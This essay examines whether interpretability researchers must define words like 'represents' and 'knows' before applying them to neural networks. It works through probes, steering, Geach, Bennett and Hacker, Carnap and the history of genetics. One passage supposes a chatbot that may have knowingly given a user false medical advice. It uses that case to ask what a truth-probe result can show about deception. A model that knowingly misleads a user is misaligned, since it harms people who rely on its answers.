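# Using "representation", "knowledge" and "inference" of neural networks before they are defined

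## The words in question and what it would be to define them

Interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by studying its internal states and mechanisms. Researchers borrow many of their terms from the words we use to describe minds. They write that a network trained on a board game represents the position on the board, that a language model knows a statement is false, or that it infers an answer. Few of them define these words before using them. Researchers are divided over whether they should, and so are philosophers.

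Take an invented finding. A team feeds a language model 2,000 short statements, half of them true ("Lima is in Peru") and half false ("Lima is in Norway"), and records the model's internal state at the last word of each. In the space of those states the team finds a direction along which the true statements lie towards one end and the false ones towards the other. A cut-off on that direction sorts 95 per cent of fresh statements correctly. The finding has real counterparts: Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from several studies that found such a separation in large language models. In writing up its result, the team could choose among three sentences:

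- Position along this direction correlates with whether the statement is true.
- The model represents, along this direction, whether the statement is true.
- The model knows which statements are true.

The data behind all three are the same. What differs is how much else has to hold for the sentence to be correct.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations for that input. One token may have several thousand activations at one layer. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so researchers talk of directions in "activation space". A direction is a fixed way of weighting all *d* numbers and adding them up, and it need not match any single unit of the network.

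The simplest way to find a truth direction is subtraction. Write *h* for the list of activations that a statement produces. The team averages *h* over the true statements, averages it over the false ones, and takes the difference:

θ = (mean of *h* over true statements) − (mean of *h* over false statements)

*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, computes a truth direction in this way. Each statement's score is θ · *h*, which is higher for true statements than for false ones if the separation works.

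A probe is a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes are often logistic regressions, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and researchers on language first developed them to look for linguistic structure. A logistic regression learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and gives a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

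Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, but not that any later layer uses this information, because the probe is outside the network. A high score can also be easy to achieve. If most of the false statements contain "not", a classifier given only the wording will score well too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with a floor, the accuracy achievable from wording alone.

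Researchers test whether the network uses a state by changing that state and observing the output. In activation patching, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, they run the model on a corrupted input but replace the activations at one layer with those from a clean input. If the clean answer returns, that layer matters to the computation. In steering, they add a multiple α of a direction θ to the activations *h*, giving *h* + αθ, and check whether the answer shifts, here from FALSE towards TRUE. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes patching, which is used to locate where a network stores something, from steering, which tests whether a particular direction influences the output.

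Probing and intervening can lead to different conclusions about the same direction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a small study of one model, a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but deleting the probe's direction did not restore the true answer in any of 25 prompts.

### What "represents" adds to "correlates"

The team's first sentence is only about statistical dependence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, describes a permissive conception on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. On that view, statistical dependence is enough for representation, and a person's heart rate represents her excitement. But the dependence rarely singles out one thing. The direction will correlate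 with truth and also with whatever accompanies truth in the team's 2,000 statements, such as how often people assert a statement or whether an encyclopedia contains it.

Most philosophers use the word more strictly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves "representation" for internal entities that stand for something, and sets aside the loose usage common in AI, on which any pattern of activity qualifies. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also set the loose usage aside, and take a representation to be a component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A reader of the team's second sentence cannot tell from the word alone which usage the team follows. The sentence adds nothing to the first on the loose usage,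 but on the strict one it adds that the state is about truth in particular and that the network uses it. There is also disagreement about how much more than correlation the word requires. Baker and colleagues distinguish conceptions that require only information in a usable format from those that require the information to be used.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the everyday sense of meaning to do something. Intentional vocabulary consists of words that describe a state as being about something, such as "represents", "believes", "knows" and "infers". Intentional relations are unusual. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, a fictional character. Somebody can also believe that Hesperus is shining without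 believing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to the same planet. In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used such peculiarities as a working criterion for identifying sentences that report intentional states.

The second oddity distinguishes the team's second sentence from its first. Suppose a certain encyclopedia contains all the true statements in the sample and none of the false ones. A direction that correlates with truth in that sample then correlates equally well with being in the encyclopedia. Exchanging one description for the other cannot make the first sentence false, but it can make the second false, because standing for truth is different from standing for being in an encyclopedia. The test is rough, because this kind of exchange can also make sentences about laws of nature false.

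A state that is about something can also be wrong about it. Smoke means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire, which leaves no room for error, but a person can say "fire" where there is none. Theories that build the content of mental states out of natural regularities like that of smoke have had great trouble with such errors, as Crane (1998) notes in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*. Misrepresenting something is therefore different from failing to correlate with it. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. She reaches to the left for an object on her right, yet her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone's. Information alone therefore gives no grounds for saying that she misrepresents where the object is.

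Suppose "Sydney is the capital of Australia" falls on the true side of the team's cut-off. For a researcher who wrote the first sentence, this is one of the 5 per cent of cases that weaken the correlation. A researcher who wrote the second must decide whether the model represents a falsehood as true, or whether the direction stands for something else, perhaps what many people believe, and has classified the statement correctly. The measurement does not settle which. Baker and colleagues describe the same choice for an imagined brain area that responds alike to faces and to face-like objects such as electrical outlets. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or face-like object" and makes no mistake. Its response to an outlet becomes an error once we add that the task is to identify other humans. The philosopher Ruth Millikan builds this kind of standard into her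 definition of representation. She holds that a representation, like a heart, has a function and can therefore fail to perform it.

### What "knows" adds

The third sentence is about the model as a whole rather than a direction. Knowing, like believing, is an attitude to a proposition, which is something true or false, such as that Lima is in Peru. Chalmers stresses that both the attitude and the proposition matter. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if a system represents a complete proposition, it might take that proposition to be true, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it. A direction that separates true statements from false ones does not by itself show which attitude, if any, the model has to them.

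"Knows" is also factive, which means that a person can know only what is true. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Beliefs can be false, so "believes" is the safer word where the model may be wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that, on most accounts, a true and relevant representation counts as knowledge only if it also came about in the right way, for instance with justification. Knowledge can also be inactive, as when a sleeping person knows that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that such inactive attitudes would lie in a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, while active judgments would lie in its activations. The team measured only activations.

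### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the invented finding, the vehicle would be a state along the direction θ, and the content, on the team's reading, would be that the statement is true.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from an influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on circuits in image networks. In that paper, features are sometimes parts of the network that weights connect, and sometimes things in the picture, such as dog heads. Distinguishing vehicle from content separates the question of what the network represents from the question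 of which part of it does the representing, and the two questions may call for different methods.

The team has made good progress on the second question, since it can say exactly where its vehicle is, but little on the first. It may even show that steering along θ changes the model's answers from FALSE to TRUE. That would be evidence that the model uses the direction, but it wouldn't settle what the direction represents, since one that represents "many people believe this" might well have the same effect. Popular misconceptions would make a better test, because many people believe them but they are false.

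### Four things called a definition

A chemist's definition of gold and a court's definition of "person" serve different purposes, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) applies different standards to them. Arguments over a word like "represents" involve at least four kinds of definition.

Necessary and sufficient conditions specify exactly when a word applies, in the form "a state represents P if and only if ...". Such a definition is meant to match existing usage, so one counterexample is an objection to it, even a hypothetical one if the definition is meant to cover all possible cases. One candidate condition is that the state correlates with P. Green leaves correlate with past sunlight, but few people would say that they represent it, so the condition is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, because a thought can represent a unicorn although there are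 no unicorns for it to correlate with. Adding conditions may help, but the philosopher W. V. Quine held in 1960 that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary" by explaining its words in other terms. If he was right, no list of correlations and causal effects will ever be equivalent to "represents". The conditions sought may also concern either how people use a word, as when a lexicographer defines "gold", or the thing it refers to, as when a chemist studies gold. Conditions of the second kind are a result of research, so nobody can supply them at the outset.

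An operational definition specifies a measurement and a threshold that determine when a word applies. The team might stipulate that a model represents truth at a layer if a linear probe, trained on statements about cities, sorts at least 90 per cent of statements about chemistry correctly. Any laboratory can check whether a model meets this condition. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations. He concluded that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, though he allowed them one name where their results agree. By the same reasoning, a probe fitted by logistic regression and one fitted by difference of means would define two kinds of representing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly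 regard the full doctrine as extreme, but researchers can use an operational definition in a study without claiming that it captures the word's whole meaning.

An explication replaces a vague word with a more exact one that can do the same job in research. Rudolf Carnap, who gave the standard description of the method in 1950, required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. He also wanted the old concept clarified informally first, with examples, counterexamples and synonyms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the 2006 definition of "planet" as a successful example. Astronomers required a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. A single counterexample does not refute an explication, because the method allows departures from old usage.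 The risk, as Peter Strawson objected in 1963, is that someone who replaces an everyday concept with an exact scientific one may only "change the subject". An explication of "represents" might require that a state carry information about truth, that the network's answers depend on it, and that some of its cases count as errors. This definition names no particular instrument, unlike the team's 90 per cent rule.

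A working definition states what a word will mean in one study and is open to revision. Baker and colleagues take a representation, "as a starting point", to be a state internal to an agent that has content or stands in for something. They decline to look for a single final definition, and they use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever may or may not turn out to be a representation. Their working definition tells readers what the discussion is about, but it would not satisfy Quine, because "content" and "stands in for" are themselves intentional terms.

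"Define your terms" may be a request for any of these kinds of definition. A reviewer who asks what result would have refuted the team's claim wants an operational definition. A reviewer who objects that a thermometer would then represent too is saying that the conditions are not sufficient, and setting a threshold doesn't answer that objection. A colleague who has noticed that two laboratories use "represents" differently, and wants to combine their results, is asking for an explication. Someone who cannot follow the paper needs a working definition, and it doesn't help to tell them that philosophers have never agreed on the conditions for representation. Published demands can mix these requests. Williams and colleagues call for "precise, operationalisable and actionable" definitions of lying and deception in AI systems, which asks for both an explication and a way of measuring.

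There are four general answers to the question of what researchers should do about such words:

- They should define them first, so that everyone knows in advance what an experiment would show.
- They should define them as research proceeds, because only its results can teach them which definition is worth having.
- They need never define them, because competent use is enough, much as Newton declined to define time and space "as being well known to all".
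- They should drop them and report what they measured in plainer terms, such as "correlates with" or "changes the output".

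## Whether a word must be defined before research uses it

### The Socratic demand

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is the pious thing to do. Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro offers his own case as an example, but Socrates wants the feature that makes every pious act pious, so that he can judge any act by it. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach set out the assumptions he saw behind such demands. The argument runs roughly like this:

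1. You know that you are applying a word correctly only if you can give a general criterion for what it applies to.
2. Until you have the criterion, you cannot know that your examples are genuine, so examples are no use for finding it.
3. A definition must therefore come before any knowledge that you express with the word.

By this argument, the team that found a direction separating true statements from false ones could not know that the direction represents truth without first defining "represents". The team also could not work towards a definition from familiar cases of representing, such as maps.

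Geach gave the name "Socratic fallacy" to the idea that people can't know a word applies to something unless they can define the word. He replied that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms in which we express them, and that a set of examples sometimes explains a term better than a formal definition would. He had met the same demand among his contemporaries, as when someone remarks that machines are not even alive, let alone able to think, and a philosopher challenges him to define "alive". But a person can know that a dog is alive and a stone is not without being able to define the word. The demand also never ends, because a definition of "alive" contains further words, which would have to be defined before anyone could know that they applied.

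*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato by distinguishing two senses of "know". Geach's objection works for the everyday sense. Plato, however, ties knowledge to the ability to give an explanation, and in that stricter sense a person who cannot say what makes an act pious may be right about it without knowing it. Without a definition, she cannot know that an example is genuine, but she can still reason from examples she believes are. This weakens the demand for a definition enough to make it plausible, since anyone can start an inquiry without one, and only people who claim to understand the thing in question need to give an account of it.

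Geach's reply shows that we can know things without definitions, but not that we know how to extend a word to a new kind of case. It relies on our competence with words, which is surest in cases like those from which we learned them. People learn "alive" from animals and plants, which gives them little help with viruses. They learn "knows" by applying it to people, so someone who never misuses the word in conversation may still have no settled way of applying it to a list of activations.

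### Sense before truth

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a more radical argument in their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. They objected to a way of talking that is common among neuroscientists. Francis Crick wrote that what you see is what "your brain believes is there", and the zoologist J. Z. Young wrote that the brain contains knowledge much as books do. Others, from Hermann von Helmholtz onwards, have called perceptions the conclusions of unconscious inferences. Most critics of such sentences would ask for better evidence. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, deny that evidence could help, because "a precondition of truth is sense". Their argument has this form:

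1. A form of words that makes no sense cannot be true, so it cannot report a discovery or explain anything.
2. It makes sense to say that something knows or infers only if it could behave in ways that count as knowing or inferring.
3. Brains and their parts cannot behave in those ways.
4. "The brain knows that P" therefore makes no sense, and no experiment can show that it is true.

The premise about behaviour rests on a view of how psychological words get their meaning. When a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, her behaviour is what Bennett and Hacker call a criterion for saying that she thinks the cat is there. We learn the word "thinks" by learning that such behaviour, in such circumstances, justifies using it. Neuroscience also depends on having these criteria first, because a researcher can find the brain activity that accompanies thinking only if she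 can already tell by other means when people are thinking.

A girl who thinks the cat is on the sofa can toddle over to it and look puzzled when there is no cat. A part of her brain can do neither. Bennett and Hacker call it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, to ascribe to a part what makes sense only of the whole, and saying that part of the girl's brain thinks the cat is there commits it. A person needs a working brain to know anything, but the brain itself knows nothing, just as an aeroplane's engines do not fly. *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal, 2005), a review of their book, reports their wider claim that neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain but remain dualists in much of their theory, because they give the brain the role that Descartes gave to the soul.

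Bennett and Hacker extend the criticism to words closer to "represents". They argue that being able to work out a tree's age from its rings does not show that the tree has encoded its age, because a code requires people who agree on its conventions. Neuroscientists have found that points in the visual field correspond in an orderly way to places in the visual cortex. Bennett and Hacker accept that this is a mapping but deny that it is a map, because nothing in the brain reads it or knows its conventions.

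Bennett and Hacker treat computers separately. A computer is not part of a person, so saying that it remembers or calculates does not confuse a part with the whole. They still think it false if meant literally, because calculating requires grasping concepts and knowing rules. "The model knows which statements are true" would therefore not be open to the charge of mereological fallacy, while "layer 14 knows which statements are true" would be, even if models could know things. But the case against the whole model is weaker than the case against a brain part. For Bennett and Hacker, the behaviour that counts towards a child's believing that her father is a doctor includes her answer when someone asks where the doctor is. A language model, unlike a piece of cortex, also answers questions. They would need to show that its answers lack the understanding that makes a child's answers count, and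 they cannot show that by distinguishing parts from wholes.

### The replies of Searle and Dennett

The philosopher John Searle replied that Bennett and Hacker had confused the rules for using words with facts about what the words describe. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries quotes Searle's charge that they confuse a mental state with the behaviour that justifies us in ascribing it. We may learn the word "pain" from seeing people wince, but the wincing is not the pain itself. Searle held that consciousness occurs in the brain much as digestion occurs in the stomach. He warned that scientists who accepted Bennett and Hacker's argument could not ask how processes in the brain cause visual experiences.

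Bennett and Hacker answered Searle's objection by saying that they draw the same distinction. An animal can be in pain without showing it, and they claim only that it must be the kind of thing that could show it. They also leave scientists free to study which neural structures an animal needs in order to see. Humphries sides with them on this point, and he seems right to. Their account allows for someone who recites the alphabet in her head and displays no relevant behaviour. Searle's objection would refute the view that mental states are nothing but behaviour, but Bennett and Hacker do not hold that view.

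Daniel Dennett challenged them on different grounds, in a reply that Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* quotes at length. He agreed that it would be a mistake to ascribe full-blown belief to a part of the brain. But he said researchers had found that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that the likeness was great enough to justify stretching the words. The stretched words drop many everyday connotations, such as responsibility and comprehension. They also help researchers explain things by dividing a person into subsystems that each have some of the person's abilities, then dividing those into simpler ones, until each is so simple that a machine could do its job.

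This method works only if the explanation eventually stops using psychological words. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, requires this because ascribing an ability to a subsystem merely redescribes the ability that the researcher set out to explain. If we say that a model detects false statements because one of its layers knows which statements are false, we learn where to look, but we explain nothing until someone describes what that layer does without words like "knows".

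Bennett and Hacker object to using words in a stretched sense. They ask whether a part of the brain that "sort of believes" something has a reason to act or only a sort of reason, because without an answer nobody can tell what follows from the description. In their view, resemblance alone does not justify using a word, since a brain also resembles an ocean in being grey and wrinkled and having waves. They apply this objection to research on patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained some of these patients' odd behaviour by saying that one hemisphere does not know what the other sees. Bennett and Hacker think this adds nothing to the facts that the connection is severed and that the hemispheres have different functions.

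That criticism is too strong, because we can say what the hemisphere's ignorance means. When experimenters show such a patient a picture on the left, the signal goes to the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. "The left hemisphere does not know what the picture was" can then mean that the patient will be unable to name the picture but may still pick out the matching object with the left hand. Defined this way, the sentence makes sense, and experiments could have shown it to be wrong. But it implies less than the ordinary sentence "she does not know what the picture was". For instance, readers can't infer from it that the left hemisphere feels puzzled.

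Bennett and Hacker say that nothing in their argument prevents neuroscientists from introducing new concepts, and Balderas Rosas lists four ways a researcher can avoid their charge. She can use the word in a derivative sense, extend it by analogy, treat it as a different word that happens to be spelled the same, or use it as a metaphor. But she cannot use it in a new sense and draw conclusions that follow only from the old one. An extended word can also lose too much of its original meaning. Noam Chomsky introduced "cognizing" for people's relation to the principles of universal grammar. As Bennett and Hacker summarise it, someone who cognizes a principle cannot say what it is, does not recognise it when told, and neither learned it nor could teach it. They doubt that this is still an extension of "knowing".

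### Whether results can change what makes sense

They also assume that we can settle questions of sense before questions of fact. Humphries thinks the strongest objection to this comes from W. V. Quine, who held that no sentence divides neatly into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on the world. If Quine was right, discoveries can give us reason to revise the rules for using a word along with our beliefs.

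The word "atom", for example, comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and many who used it took indivisibility to be part of its meaning. To them, "this atom has parts" would have sounded like a contradiction. After J. J. Thomson's work on the electron in 1897, physicists came to accept that atoms have parts. They kept the word but stopped treating indivisibility as part of its meaning. Bennett and Hacker could reply that physicists had changed the concept, so the sentence was still nonsensical in its old sense. That may be right, but then their conclusion that no experiment can repair the sentence applies only while we keep the old sense. Experiments may still give us good reason to adopt a new one.

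The chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards and adds that neuroscientists who know of it do not accept it. The neuroscientists' reaction carries some weight because, if the rules for a word come from how competent speakers use it, neuroscientists have a practice of their own, having used "represents" of neurons for decades. But that shows only that their usage has a sense, not that they all use the word in the same sense or keep it separate from the everyday one.

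### The danger of defining too early

Researchers who want to define a word later usually argue that nobody knows enough at the start. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote in 1986 that to "force precision by grinding out premature definitions enlightens nobody". Four years later Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, acted on the same principle. They proposed to look for the neural basis of consciousness without defining consciousness, because any formal definition at that stage would probably be misleading, too narrow or both. The argument is:

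1. A good definition of a natural phenomenon depends on knowing what the phenomenon is.
2. Researchers do not know this when they begin.
3. A definition made then is likely to include the wrong cases or exclude the right ones.
4. A rough shared understanding is enough to begin with.
5. Researchers should therefore begin without a formal definition and seek one when they know more.

Whether research can use a word before defining it depends largely on what people already understand by it. Crick and Koch say that everyone has a rough idea of what consciousness means, but they also narrow the subject. They set aside its purpose, self-consciousness, the private quality of experiences and whether octopuses or fruit flies are conscious, and choose one case, visual awareness that need not enter long-term memory. They also identify contrasts that an experiment could use. Deep anaesthesia and dreamless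 sleep probably lack the essential features of consciousness. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual cortex, can point fairly accurately at objects they say they do not see. Comparing such cases might reveal which neural activity accompanies awareness.

Francis Crick and Christof Koch postponed defining consciousness but described in some detail what they were studying, and that was enough for a hypothesis that could fail. They suggested that visual awareness involves neurons firing together in a rhythm of about 40 to 70 cycles per second. In 2003, without having first agreed on a definition, they revised their theory and wrote that they no longer thought synchronised firing of this kind was sufficient.

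Leaving "consciousness" undefined caused a problem in Crick and Koch's paper. They could not decide whether an animal under light anaesthesia is partly conscious, and they remark that this would not matter if so many experiments on mammals did not take place in that state. A borderline case matters only when someone needs to classify it, and here the classification affected which experiments counted as evidence about consciousness.

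Starting from shared examples is also harder with neural networks than with consciousness. Readers can get a rough idea of what "conscious" means by thinking of their own experience. But the review by Baker and colleagues found that researchers use "represents" differently: some require only that a state carry information, while others require that the system use it. Suppose a probe can read a truth direction that the network does not use. The first group would call this a clear case of representation and the second a clear case of its absence, so the two groups cannot start from the same examples.

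### How "gene" did without a definition

Writing later for general readers, Crick and Koch invited anyone who thought they were avoiding the question to try defining "gene". "Gene" is the usual example of a word that was useful to scientists well before anyone could say what it referred to.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever in the reproductive cells determines inherited traits, and he wanted the word to be free of any hypothesis about what that was. Geneticists could still investigate genes through breeding. If a pea plant's seed shape depends on one pair of alternatives, round and wrinkled, with round dominant, then crossing two plants that each carry both should produce about three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Other results would count against that hypothesis. From 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group worked with fruit flies and used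 how often traits separated in inheritance to work out the order of genes along the chromosomes. In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference at the level of their experiments.

Later discoveries changed what "gene" meant. Biochemists connected genes with enzymes in the early 1940s and then with DNA. Until the 1950s, geneticists could treat the gene as the smallest unit of function, mutation and recombination. Seymour Benzer then found, in viruses that infect bacteria, that a stretch of DNA acting as one functional unit contains many places where it can mutate or recombine. He gave each of the three units its own name. In 1977 biologists found that genes can be interrupted by DNA that does not code for protein, and it later became clear that one gene can yield several proteins. An early definition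 of the gene as an indivisible bead on a chromosome would have been wrong in several ways.

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accept that scientists may need to work without definitions when they study something new, with genes and viruses as examples. But geneticists did have some shared criteria. Johannsen gave a working definition by saying what role a gene was to play, and breeding experiments then gave researchers common ways of telling whether one gene or several affected a trait. They did not yet have an account of what genes are made of or how they work. Favela and Machery say that a concept shows signs of being imprecise when researchers are uncertain what must be true for it to apply, or what follows when it does. Morgan's geneticists could often answer both questions for their own experiments.

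### Whether the successes are a fair sample

People who defend undefined terms naturally mention "gene", which survived, and forget terms that did not. This matters because most scientific terms probably start without a strict definition, whether or not they later succeed. Suppose a hypothetical science introduces 100 terms, ten with early definitions and 90 without, and that five of the ten and 20 of the 90 succeed. A historian who looks only at the 25 successes will find that 80 per cent began undefined, even though 50 per cent of the terms with early definitions succeeded and only 22 per cent of the others did. The example could as easily have favoured undefined terms, but a list of successes alone can't show which kind of term succeeds more often.

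"Phlogiston" is one of the failures. Many eighteenth-century chemists used the word for a substance that things release when they burn. Metals that react with air when heated were also supposed to lose phlogiston, yet they gain weight. Some chemists replied that phlogiston had negative weight, and others found other explanations. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier complained that chemists had not strictly defined phlogiston, so it could fit any explanation they wanted. In their accounts, he said, it sometimes had weight and sometimes did not, and it sometimes passed through the walls of a vessel that contained it at other times.

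Defining phlogiston would not have made it real, and chemists who believed in it made discoveries even though the concept was vague. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen while thinking of it as air without phlogiston. But the vagueness protected the theory from results that should have counted against it. Geneticists could not so easily adjust the gene to fit an unexpected ratio, and when Benzer's results showed that the old criteria for a gene picked out different units, he divided the concept. The two histories differ less in when anyone defined the word than in whether the people who used it let results count against their claims. A researcher who says that a model represents truth can ask what result would make her withdraw the word "represents". If she would respond to a failed intervention with "represents, but does not use" and to a failed probe with "represents in a form that the probe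 cannot read", she is protecting her claim from evidence as Lavoisier's opponents protected phlogiston.

An objection to a similar comparison gives another reason to be careful with "gene" as a model. In *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, who think some ambiguity is unavoidable in neuroscience, compare "representation" with "homology", the biologists' word for the correspondence between, say, a human arm and a bat's wing. They cite Günter Wagner's warning that a premature definition suggests "precision where there is none". A reader objected in a comment that homology is a biological relation throughout, whereas representation brings a notion of meaning into a description of physical causes, and no number of correlations will settle what a state means. The objection assumes that meaning can't be explained in terms of causes, functions and use,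 though many philosophers have tried to explain it that way. It still applies to the comparison with "gene", because biologists learned what genes were made of by discovering DNA, but finding the exact direction that carries information about truth doesn't settle what that direction represents.

One case of research that succeeded before defining its words refutes the claim that research must always wait for definitions, even if people chose the case because it succeeded. Choosing cases this way is a problem only for the broader claim that leaving words undefined is generally a good policy.

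### Improving the word on the way

Carnap's method of explication offers an alternative to defining a word at the outset or waiting until research has finished. His argument for replacing a vague word with a more exact one can be put like this:

1. A word that serves well in everyday life may be too vague for a particular scientific task.
2. For that task, a more exact concept can do the job better without matching the old word in every case.
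3. Researchers can judge the replacement by what it lets them do, so they need not first find the one true meaning of the old word.
4. They may therefore replace the word when a task requires it and improve the replacement later.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". The older word covered any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because the animals in the narrower group have far more in common, so more generalizations hold for them. Carnap called this fruitfulness. The zoologists had found a better way of grouping animals for zoology, which doesn't mean that everyone who called a whale a fish had misunderstood English.

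His other example, the replacement of "warm" by temperature, shows how a definition can start from examples that later turn out to be doubtful. A person can tell boiling water from ice without a thermometer, and the first makers of thermometers needed such judgments to check whether their instruments' readings made sense. Once they had good instruments, they could correct the judgments. For example, an iron railing feels colder than a wooden bench on a cold day, although both have the same temperature. This avoids the circle in the Socratic demand, because the early examples only had to be good enough to lead to a better standard, which researchers could then use to reject some of them.

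Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a more exact one may only change the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. The book may be accurate, but the man was not asking about the circulation of blood. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that for a specific purpose a special tool may be better, such as the microtome that cuts slices for the microscope.

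Both comparisons are good, because they apply to different situations. Suppose a user asks whether a chatbot knew that the medical advice it gave her was false. A researcher has explicated "the model knows that P is false" as "P scores on the false side of the truth direction, and moving that score changes the model's answer". He checks and tells her that it did know. If she only wants to predict the model's answers after an intervention, this may be what she needs. But she probably wants to find out whether it deceived her, and whether she should trust it less than a model that was merely mistaken. His answer is correct by his definition, but it changes the subject, because nothing in that definition supports a conclusion about deception or trust.

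Carnap's requirement that the new concept be similar to the old one does not prevent this, because two concepts can agree on most cases and still support different conclusions. A person using an explication must also say which of the conclusions people drew from the old word still follow. The researcher could tell the user that he can predict what the model will say under certain changes but cannot tell whether it meant to mislead her. He could also give his concept a new name, so that she would not draw the old conclusions by habit.

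### Which conclusions are compatible

If Geach is right, a team can know what it has found before it can define all its terms, so its paper does not need to list necessary and sufficient conditions for representation. Even if the defence of Plato also succeeds, the team must explain why its direction counts as a representation only if it claims to understand why. If Crick and Koch are also right, the team may be wise to postpone that explanation until there are more experimental results. Crick and Koch would still expect the team to name the cases it is studying, as they did.

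If Bennett and Hacker's argument succeeds, it applies as soon as a research team writes "knows" or "represents". Either the word's ordinary sense must apply to what the team is describing, or the team must use another sense and draw no conclusions from the ordinary one. This doesn't require a final theory of knowledge. An explication, which gives the word a more precise sense, is enough if it also answers Strawson by stating which conclusions from the ordinary sense no longer follow. The team might therefore start with a rough understanding, state a working sense in its first paper, and replace that sense when its results show a distinction that the word doesn't capture.

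Some of the positions conflict. The strong Socratic demand rules out beginning with examples, as geneticists did. Bennett and Hacker also disagree with Quine's followers about what to say when a new sense of a word proves useful. For Bennett and Hacker, the researchers have chosen to talk about something else under the same name, whereas a Quinean may say that they have learned more about what they were already discussing. The disagreement affects how to interpret a later success, but both sides can ask the team now to say what it takes the sentence to imply.

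## What vision science did without settled definitions

Vision science is a closer precedent than genetics for using words like "represents" before they are defined, because a gene, unlike a representation, is not about anything. Vision scientists have described unconscious processes in perception as inferences since the nineteenth century, and many have called the results representations since the 1970s. They have never agreed on what counts as an inference or a representation, but their models can predict how tall a bar will seem to someone who sees and touches it at the same time.

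### Helmholtz's unconscious inferences

As a small boy in Potsdam, Hermann von Helmholtz saw people high on a church tower, took them for dolls and asked his mother to reach up and get them. Later, as a physicist and physiologist, he told the story in his treatise on the optics of the eye to show that people have to learn to see distance. A nearby doll and a distant person can cast images of the same size on the retina. Helmholtz held that adults conclude from past experience, without noticing, that they are seeing a distant person.

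Anyone can check another of his examples with a finger. Pressing lightly on the outer corner of a closed eye produces a glow that seems to come from the side near the nose. The pressure excites nerve fibres in the outer part of the retina, which light normally reaches from the nose side. Written out as an argument, the inference is:

1. Whenever these fibres were active before, there was a light on the nose side.
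2. These fibres are active now.
3. There is a light on the nose side.

In *The Facts in Perception*, an 1878 address in Berlin, Helmholtz explained in what sense such inferences are unconscious. The first premise comes from many past experiences that the person has forgotten and need not have put into words. The second is the new sense impression. In the case of the finger, the conclusion is false, and knowing about the finger does not change where the glow appears.

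Helmholtz compared perception with understanding one's native language. Children learn what words mean from examples of their use. As adults they understand a sentence at once, without effort, and can't say when or from which examples they learned its words. The speed of perception therefore does not show that it is innate. Helmholtz was answering physiologists who thought that people are born able to see where things are.

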